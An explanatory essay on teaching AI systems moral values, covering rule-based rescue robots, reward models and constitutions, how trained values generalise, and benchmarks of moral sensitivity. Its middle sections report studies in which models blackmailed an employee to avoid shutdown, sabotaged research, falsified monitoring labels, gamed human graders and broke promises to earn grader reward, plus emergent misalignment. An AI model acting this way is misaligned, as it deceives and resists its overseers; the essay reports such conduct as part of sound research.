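When one H-bot headed for the hole, the rescuer cut it off every time. The researchers then added a second H-bot, at the same distance from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the rescuer saved one H-bot in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14. In many of the failures, it started towards one, detected the danger to the other and turned back, leaving too little time to reach either. The simulation restarted every half-second, so nothing made the robot finish a rescue it had begun. It often succeeded only because small differences in position or timing led it to detect one danger first.

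Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaker because, they argued, such a rule needs an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. But there was time to save one H-bot, so sticking to a choice mattered more than having a better moral theory. Almost any tie-breaker would have helped, even "go to the one on the left", provided the robot stuck to it.

Prediction does have an advantage in new cases. The robot's programmers didn't have to list every situation in which it should risk a collision, because it could predict when a collision would help. But it could predict only what its simulation contained. The researchers had put the hole in the simulation in advance, and the robot could not respond to other changes in its surroundings. Sharkey adds that its behaviour was specific to one situation and that its programmers had effectively made its choices for it.

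Designers can also combine prediction with rules. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, ran five simulated rescue agents through the same 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario had five victims and a map with hazard zones, and each agent had orders to save one particular victim before a deadline. One agent, Dutiful, avoided the hazard zones and stopped for another victim only if it could still reach the assigned one in time. When crossing a hazard zone took extra time, Dutiful saved its assigned victim in 81.2% of runs and rescued more people on average than any other agent.

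The researchers then removed the extra time, so entering a hazard zone still broke a rule but no longer slowed the agent down. An agent with no moral rules now saved its assigned victim every time, while Dutiful did so in only 81.1% of runs. Dutiful still rescued more people overall, because the other agent ignored everyone except its assigned victim. But in nearly one run in five, a rule that no longer protected anyone kept Dutiful from saving the person it had promised to save.

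### Why the exceptions might never run out

Aristotle discussed this kind of failure in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that lawmakers have to write in general terms and that some cases won't fit. His remedy was equity, which means deciding as the lawmaker would have decided if present. He compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. A programmer could write "ignore any rule when its authors would have wanted you to", but the rules don't contain the information the robot would need to work out what they would have wanted.

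People who write a rule sometimes don't know how it should apply to a case they did not foresee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but less clearly a child's electric toy car. Hart called this kind of uncertainty open texture. A longer definition of "vehicle" would help only up to a point, because people who want a quiet park may never have considered how much quiet they would give up so that children can play. They have to decide that when the toy car arrives. The word "harm" in Asimov's First Law has the same problem. Clarke describes an Asimov story in which a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them.

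John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules can capture what a good person knows. However carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. He thought a good person has a trained sensitivity to what a situation requires, which rules cannot replace.

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy defended particularism, on which the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but perhaps not if I find out that you stole it from a library. Similarly, Spooner's better odds counted in favour of saving him, but they might not have if he had got them by taking Sarah's life jacket.

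A fixed ranking of rules can fail in cases no one foresaw. Baum and colleagues describe a simulated agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. One rule requires it to wait if someone is on the bridge, since crossing would knock them into the river, and another requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. When the rules conflict, rescue takes priority, so the agent crosses. That may be right if it can come back for the person it knocks in. If it can't, it has killed one person to save another, and in Thomson's footbridge case most people refuse to kill one person even to save several. The ranking doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, calls pushing someone in to make a rescue arguably sound reasoning, but also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and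 their probabilities.

### In defence of principles

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can depend on context and still follow principles, because a principle can mention the context. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it" is still a rule. They also allow principles with an open-ended clause, under which a fact counts as a reason unless another feature of the situation explains why it doesn't. This is a good answer to Dancy, but it doesn't help a programmer much, because a machine that follows such a principle still has to recognise the feature that makes the difference.

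Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argued that right acts must share some pattern. People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, often in agreement with one another. This would be hard to explain if right acts had nothing in common that a finite mind could pick up. Particularists can answer that the pattern may be impossible to state in non-moral terms. If so, written rules would not capture it, although a system that learned from examples might.

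In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker argued that an act is wrong if it breaks the code whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences, taking into account the effort of teaching it. People can't learn thousands of exceptions, so the best code is fairly simple, with a rule about preventing disasters that can override the others. His argument is still relevant to machines, because the people around a robot must be able to predict what it will do. A computer can easily store thousands of exceptions, but those people can't learn that many.

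Kuipers (2016), in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, illustrates the value of predictability with the rule of driving on the right. If people could drive anywhere on the road, everyone would have to go slowly to protect themselves. He also asks whether anyone would feel comfortable on a footbridge with a person known to push people off when doing so would save more lives.

Written rules also make a machine's decisions easier to inspect and debate. After the crash, an investigator could find the rule that led the robot to rescue Spooner, and a parliament could debate whether to change it. Germany debated similar rules for automated cars before any of them faced such a choice. A rescuer acting on intuition might choose better, but nobody could vote on that choice beforehand.

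### Does emotion supply the missing exceptions?

Spooner would say that a human rescuer doesn't need a rule about children, because pity for the girl is enough. Feeling is sometimes enough. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed Mark Twain's story of a boy who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is doing wrong, since he has learned to think of Jim as somebody's property, but he can't bring himself to hand Jim over. Out of sympathy, he makes the exception that his principles should have contained. He never corrects the principles, though, and concludes that he must be wicked.

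Sympathy also leads people to make exceptions they shouldn't. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) told participants about Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for help, and gave them the chance to move her ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. A third of the participants asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. The other children also deserved sympathy, but nobody had asked the participants to imagine how those children felt.

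Kuipers proposes a robot in which emotion works like a set of quick rules. A pattern such as one person harming another triggers a reaction fast enough for emergencies. When the results are unsatisfactory, the rules are revised through slower reflection, mostly in discussion among many people. In this model, an emotional reaction can be as badly suited to a new case as any other rule.

Besides signaling that something has gone wrong, different feelings draw attention to different facts. Pity for Sarah draws attention to her age, while indignation on Spooner's behalf draws attention to the order the robot ignored. Each suggests an exception the designers could consider, but they would still need to decide whether it is justified. The case for the waiver is better than the case for the child, even if most viewers feel the pity more strongly.

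A machine could get some of these warnings without emotion. Software can detect that two of its rules conflict, and Winfield's robot could have counted how often it changed direction. Detecting that a rule has given a clear but wrong answer is much harder. The robot in the film had no conflict to report, because the odds determined its choice.

Baum and colleagues leave this kind of detection to a person they call the moral judge. Dargasz describes an agent that has no rule about drowning people, so it continues its delivery when somebody falls into the river. The judge tells the agent that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a rule that it can apply the next time someone falls in.

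## Do trained values carry over to new situations?

The moral judge in Dargasz's design corrects the delivery robot one case at a time, and each correction becomes a rule that people can read. Developers of learned systems also correct them case by case, often millions of times, but these corrections only change numbers inside the system. A system may therefore match its developers' judgments on every case they showed it and unexpectedly differ on the next one.

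### Verdicts, comparisons and principles

The most direct way to give a machine values is to train it to imitate human moral judgements. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million everyday judgements, such as that it is rude to ignore a friend's phone call. Delphi handled some combinations of details surprisingly well. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. But members of the public soon got it to class genocide as okay "if it makes everybody happy". Presumably, its training examples had mostly paired phrases about making people happy with harmless acts.

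Developers of today's assistants rely more on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code, from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips. The method trains a second system, called a reward model, to give every output a score *r*. It then turns two scores into the probability that a person would prefer output A to output B:

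```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
```

Here exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the main system produce high-scoring outputs more often.

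Developers can also start from a written statement of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the company's original method, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues described in 2022, a language model criticised its own answers against a principle, revised them, and trained on the revisions. It also judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and these judgements replaced human comparisons about harmful content. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is much longer, and most of it explains the company's reasons. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping to make biological weapons, but Anthropic otherwise prefers judgement to rules, partly because a narrow rule can teach the wrong general lesson. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help to everyone who is upset, even when that won't help them, might learn to put protecting itself ahead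 of the needs of the person it is talking to.

Someone or something still has to interpret the principles, and developers often leave this to a model that acts as judge. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that such judges are inconsistent. In one of their examples, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and an AI system suggests trying it for a few weeks without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when given only a rule about regulated advice, but not when given the same rule within OpenAI's full rulebook for its models. The judges' inconsistencies were almost always lenient in this way and became more common as the set of rules grew. Further training for the judge and clearer rules both helped, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably do so.

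### Two rules that fit the same cases

Suppose developers train a rescue robot on thousands of examples in which a rescuer can save only one of two people. In every example, the younger person is also more likely to survive, as when a fit twenty-year-old and a frail eighty-year-old are trapped in a fire. The human teachers nearly always choose the younger person. The rules "save the younger person" and "save the person more likely to survive" then fit the examples equally well.

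In the crash, the two rules lead to different choices, because Sarah was younger and Spooner was more likely to survive. A robot that had learned the first rule would try to save Sarah, and one that had learned the second would try to save Spooner. The data doesn't show which rule the teachers meant, and they may never have considered the question.

The preference formula shows how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose the reward model adds *a* points for rescuing the younger person and *b* points for rescuing the likelier survivor. In every training example, the teachers' usual choice leads by *a* + *b*. If they make that choice 95% of the time, training will bring *a* + *b* to about 2.94, but it can't determine how much of that total goes to youth and how much to the odds of survival. At the crash, Spooner leads by *b* − *a*, so whom the model favors depends entirely on that division.

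| Points for youth (*a*) | Points for odds (*b*) | Preference for the usual choice in training | Preference for Spooner at the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 95% | 50% |
| 2.94 | 0 | 95% | 5% |

Another million examples of the same kind would not help. Many training methods tend to produce small weights, which here would give the even split in the middle row. The robot would then have no preference between Spooner and Sarah, although nobody had trained it to be indifferent.

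The developers could add cases in which the two rules lead to different choices, such as a dying child and a healthy adult. That would solve this problem, but they can only add such cases for rules they have thought of. The people rescued in the examples may also have been lighter, nearer to the door, or more likely to be shouting, and the robot might have learned a rule based on any of these coincidences.

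Machines have made mistakes like this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples. Trainers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A system for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than signs of the disease.

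### What children bring to the lesson

Children face the same ambiguity. When a toddler hits his brother in the kitchen on a Tuesday and his mother says "don't do that", she could be objecting only to hitting in kitchens, or only to hitting on Tuesdays. Children don't draw either conclusion. One explanation is that the toddler shares his mother's emotional make-up. His brother's crying upsets both of them, so both are already paying attention to it, and she doesn't have to explain that it is what matters.

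John McDowell, who thought that rules could not capture what a good person knows, gave an explanation of this kind in *Virtue and Reason*. He took it from Stanley Cavell, who observed that nothing guarantees that people will apply a word to new cases in the same way. They mostly do because they share "routes of interest and feeling". If people also extend moral lessons this way, a child can learn from a few examples because child and teacher find the same things alarming, funny or sad. This is a better argument for Spooner's view of robots than his own, because it explains how a machine without those reactions could get all the examples right and still fail in new cases.

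Learners can use statistical reasoning as well as feeling. Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2016) taught people unfamiliar rules by showing them examples of violations. When every example involved somebody causing a bad result, never merely allowing one, people concluded that the rule only forbade causing it. This inference is sound because a broader rule would probably have produced some examples of people allowing bad results. A machine can reason this way too. But it can't use this reasoning to choose between a rule that favors youth and one that favors better odds, because the absence of dying children from the examples would be equally surprising under either rule.

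Shared feelings may not lead a pupil to the right hypothesis either. They rule out silly ones, such as saving whoever is nearer to the door. But pity draws most people towards the girl, and if the teachers meant the pupil to go by the odds, as a triage nurse might, he would learn the wrong rule by following his pity. Sharing his teachers' emotional make-up helps him guess what they feel, which is useful only when they want him to act on that feeling.

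### Does human text carry the same guidance?

A defender of machines can reply that language models do not have to learn from examples alone. Their training text includes discussions of triage, lifeboats and grieving parents, and many arguments that distinguish a victim's age from the chance of saving them. A model does not need to feel pity to learn that people treat a child's age as relevant to a rescue and the colour of her coat as irrelevant. If its training examples came from a hospital's emergency plan, it could probably infer that the choices in them were based on the chance of saving each patient.

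This reply is convincing about what a model knows, but less so about which values it will adopt. People have written about cruelty and revenge as well as kindness, so a model that can predict all of this text has also learned how cruel and vengeful people think.

Anthropic's experience with its own models suggests that text can mislead a model as well as guide it. In 2025, the company tested language models from several developers in fictional workplace dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model reads a firm's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Developers call such behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departs from what they intended.

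Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but the dilemmas required it to act on its own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from text in pretraining, so it treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would. It could have learned this behavior from many fictional machines, such as VIKI in *I, Robot*. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

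### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to correct the behaviour. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before extra training, it misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

They first gave it about 10,000 examples of very similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well, but this hardly helped. They then rewrote the examples so that the AI also discussed its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice were much less like the test, but they produced the best results for the amount of training.

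| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, meaning words or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

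Training on advice also carried over further in a separate automated audit, where Kutasov and colleagues tested the models in a wide range of other situations. The model trained on advice did best, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour. The same pattern appears in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas before releasing it. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

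The rescue example suggests why giving reasons might help. A teacher who says "save her, because she is more likely to live" tells the pupil which of the two rules to learn. The AI's reasons for not blackmailing Kyle, such as respect for his privacy and for the company's right to replace it, also apply to many cases that don't involve blackmail.

However, the experiment does not prove that the reasons made the difference. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote every answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so ordinary advice, which presumably also contained reasons, had very little effect. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it could also have changed the tone or thoroughness of the answers.

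Another experiment came closer to giving a model an emotional history, though a fictional one. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The narrator explained how the AI character set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm. Because the model's knowledge of characters comes largely from writing about people, the researchers hoped it would generalise as a psychologically healthy person does. They are not sure that the psychological content mattered, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

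After the training, the model had learned the Claude character's values without fully adopting them. It gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believes and when they asked what the model itself believes, a gap that G.K.'s interviewers might have recognised.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Values learned from a narrow task can also carry over to other situations in harmful ways. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant slipped security flaws into its code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humanity, and it recommended dangerous acts to people who said they were bored. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

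In one control experiment, the code was equally insecure, but the users had requested it for a computer security class. That model still answered normally. Both models had learned to write the same kind of code, so the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the assistant's intentions.

Most programmers who write insecure code don't want to enslave people, so the model drew a much broader lesson than a person would. But the step it made, from a treacherous act to a treacherous character, is familiar from novels. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an internal pattern that grew stronger after training of this kind and that, in ordinary text, responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. So models do seem to learn from human text which kinds of behaviour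 go together, though they can apply what they learn absurdly.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises studies that produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in three other families of models, and even a very small addition to a model's weights could cause it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

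The same researchers then tried to repair the model by strengthening an internal pattern for honesty that they had taken from the original version. One form of the repair raised the honesty score to 79.4%, well above where it had started, but 24.2% of the model's answers were still misaligned. Restoring honesty did not fully correct the model's other behavior, which suggests that narrow training does more than shift a model along a single scale from good to bad.

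In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage is also uneven: a narrowly trained model can answer some questions badly and others well. The model's internal activity when it read a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. This suggests that how a lesson spreads depends on associations the model already has, as it would with a child. They also varied the pace of training to see whether the model could learn the narrow task equally well without the broad harm, but did not find a convincing way to do it.

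### How far does good training reach?

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, the head of another team at the same company was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A negative result from OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about AIs that behave well or badly. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, where the model chatted with users or acted on its own, the choice of documents made little difference.

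This seems to conflict with Kutasov's finding that the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. But the later training in that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents taught. Training in reasoning mostly rewards correct answers and may have overwritten it. The companies also used different documents and models. If overwriting is the explanation, teaching a model good values through documents does not protect those values from later training that rewards something else.

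Training against a failure that has already been identified can evidently carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to invent training methods against ten specific failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the targeted failure on a test the agents had not used, in long audit conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods may have carried over because the agents had to improve results on several tests at once and couldn't succeed by fitting a single one. Anthropic adds that the audits are only a proxy for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks.

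Variety also helped in Kutasov's experiments. The researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety conversations. Claude then improved faster on the three dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use for the requests and it never used them. In the rescue example, more varied training cases would make it less likely that youth and good odds go together in all of them.

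But all of this evidence comes from tests, which cover only situations that somebody thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that no developer can test a model in every environment it might encounter. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and not always as one would expect. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

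Researchers still find new failures when they look for them. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Anthropic warns against reading much into how often this happened, because the researchers were searching for interesting failures and tailored many scenarios to the models they were testing. The cases do show that a model can pass its developer's standard tests and still fail in ways the tests missed.

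### Care or approval?

A trained model could behave well in every new situation anyone tried and still have learned the wrong thing. In one of OpenAI's early experiments with human comparisons, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be holding it.

"Help people" and "do whatever the grader rewards" are another pair of rules that fit the same cases. The grader is the person or program that scores a model's behaviour in training. Adding a dying child to the examples separates a rule based on youth from one based on odds of survival. Care and approval-seeking are harder to separate, because a model that follows the approval-seeking rule will give the right answer to any new example that the grader marks correctly.

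The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska tested this in young children by telling them not to touch some attractive toys, leaving them alone in the room, and watching what they did. A language model may suspect that someone is always watching, so Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model believed about the grader and kept its surroundings the same.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI had behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. In the test, a supervisor asked each copy to promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task.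 A model that cared about honesty, or about what its developers wanted, should not break the promise more often just because the grader would reward it.

The models came from different stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, a run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

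| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would fail it for an unfinished task, and then made the promise and broke it.

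The researchers also tried the method on morally unimportant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, the leadership and an invented European law. Its preferences changed comparatively little when two of those other parties conflicted in the documents, so it had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

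The invented documents might have created the effect, so the researchers tested the method on three models, each trained to please a particular party. It identified the favoured party every time on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it failed to show that the model trained to please users preferred them to the grader. The results about promises also come from one training run of one model, which lacked the safety training that a released assistant would receive. They show that rewarding success can teach a model to seek approval, but not every assistant has necessarily learned to do so.

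Siding with the leadership doesn't show that a model cares about the supervisor, either. A model that kept its promise because OpenAI wanted it to would pass this test, and so would an obedient employee with no interest in the supervisor. To test for care, researchers could train copies of a model to believe that neither the grader nor the company minds whether it keeps the promise, and vary only what the supervisor stands to lose. If the model kept its promise more often when breaking it would make the supervisor lose a job than when it would do the supervisor no harm, a desire for approval could not easily explain the difference.

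## How well do language models judge moral cases?

A model that only seeks approval can still give excellent moral advice, so good answers don't show what produced them. Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 *Nature* paper (summarised in UAB Reporter, 2026). Performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while competence means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A student who has memorised the answers to an ethics exam performs well without being competent.

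Language models are much like that student, since their training text includes most published moral tests and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues want testers to write new cases in which the familiar answer is wrong. In one of their cases, artificial insemination makes a man both father and half-brother to the same child. A model that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might condemn this as incest.

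Moral cases also contain many considerations whose relevance depends on context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant facts and check that only the relevant ones change the answer. Moving the crash in *I, Robot* to a different day should not change a model's answer. Cutting Spooner's chance of survival from 45% to 12% should at least make the model reconsider, because Sarah's was 11%.

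Reasonable disagreement is harder to account for in a test. Moral views vary between people and cultures, so a tester can't simply mark "save Spooner" as correct, but can still reject a bad reason for saving him, such as the colour of his coat. Haas and colleagues suggest that different cultures may need their own tests. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The paper's argument supports only the weaker claim that existing tests can't show whether current systems are morally competent.

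### What most tests leave out

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 66 used fixed cases, and only two let the situation change in response to what the model did. All but one asked for verdicts, and fewer than half also asked for reasons. Most compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often the majority view of a group of people. Only ten considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from that answer.

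In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues mainly criticize researchers for nearly always picking out the relevant facts beforehand. A typical case is a short paragraph in which almost every sentence matters. This removes the need for moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which facts in a messy situation matter morally. A third of the papers tested this ability in some way, but Snoswell and colleagues found only one that gave models a raw stream of information to search through. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

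In a test, a model might read two sentences saying that the care robot's owner has not moved for an hour and that he skipped his heart pills. The robot itself would have a day's worth of sounds and images, including the kettle, the television, a neighbour's dog and an unopened pill box. If its designers had foreseen this situation, they could have told it to check the pill box. In a situation they had not foreseen, the robot would have to notice the important fact for itself, and good reasoning could not make up for missing it.

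### Twelve published cases and twelve new ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared the moral sensitivity of six language models with that of 22 lay people. For each case, the models and the people listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among these features by importance, explained why each mattered, reached an overall judgement, and identified what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which came from a machine, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

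The researchers turned these choices into scores with the formula that reward models use, so the scores give the probability that a judge would prefer one answer to another.

Their first experiment used 12 cases from published research. The second used everyday stories from an unpublished collection, which GPT-4o rewrote without morally loaded words. The stories mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. This time, professional philosophers answered as well as new lay people, and the researchers recruited 586 new judges. The table shows how often a judge would prefer each answer to a lay person's when the task was to identify relevant features.

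| Who answered | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Philosophers | did not take part | no significant difference |

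On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three models were worse than people at finding the relevant features, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, were also worse at weighing them. But all six models gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did, and Gemini was better than people at noticing what information was missing. The models seem to have trouble picking out the relevant facts rather than reasoning about them.

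The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task. Perhaps lay people analyse everyday moral problems just as well. But the judges were lay people too, and may have preferred answers that sounded like their own. The machines' scores are also uncertain, because a judge may reward a fluent style without noticing that the answer misses something.

The comparison also favoured the humans, because for each case Kilov and colleagues used the best of several lay answers and the best of three philosophers' answers, but took the first answer from each model. Even so, the gaps were modest, and judges would prefer Claude's list to the lay person's about four times in ten.

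The cause of the drop is also unclear. The new cases contained irrelevant details, but they also told different stories and could not have appeared in the models' training data, and most of the judges lived in Britain instead of North America. To isolate the effect of distraction, researchers would have to test the same story with and without the irrelevant details.

### The same case with added noise

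*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the same laboratory, made that comparison with more recent models. It used 1,000 moral cases written by AI systems, covering subjects such as harm, fairness and loyalty in settings from private life to public institutions. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the relevant features of each case. They then repeated the task with distractions. Sometimes the case contained extra details, and sometimes it followed an unrelated chat or one of the short emotional stories that *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) had used to shift models' verdicts.

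The researchers compared the two lists with software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists about two unrelated cases scored about 0.61. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently had little effect on what those features were. A very small, older model did far worse, with scores close to 0.61 under several kinds of distraction, so the method can detect at least large failures.

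This is good evidence that irrelevant text no longer throws leading models off completely. It doesn't show that they are more sensitive than people, because no people did the task. But Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying relevant features. He co-authored both experiments, but neither supports so strong a claim. In the earlier one, no model was significantly better than even lay people at identifying them on the new cases.

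Stable answers can also be bad. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model would get a perfect score if it gave the same generic list for every version of a case. Averaging can also hide the omission of the feature that matters most. Suppose a model lists ten features of the original case. In the noisy version, nine reappear with a similarity of 0.86, but the one that should have decided the case is missing, and the closest thing to it scores 0.61. The average is still 0.835, well within the range of the eight models.

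The cases may also have been easier. When choosing the final thousand, the researchers preferred those that scored highest on a dictionary of morally charged words. They had removed such words in *Discerning What Matters* because the words give the answer away. When a story mentions betrayal and cruelty, a reader can easily tell what to list, even if the story also contains many irrelevant details.

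### Marking models against philosophers

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for a good answer. In some scenarios the model advises a person, and in others it has to decide what to do itself. Philosophers wrote the criteria, which include whether an answer identifies everyone affected. Leading models typically met 60% to 75% of the criteria, weighted by importance.

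Zhu and Lazar (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this seemingly mediocre grade can't be compared with a philosopher's, because the philosophers wrote the marking criteria and only the models wrote essays. When three leading models were asked to write criteria too, they included between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also rewrote the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that were too narrow to apply to most good answers, which raised the models' average essay score from 70.9% to 89.3%.

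The models look much better on the new task, but it hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' points. Its essays satisfied only 54.4% of the original criteria, compared with 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even a weak model can evidently identify the sorts of things that can matter in a moral problem, but applying them in an answer is harder.

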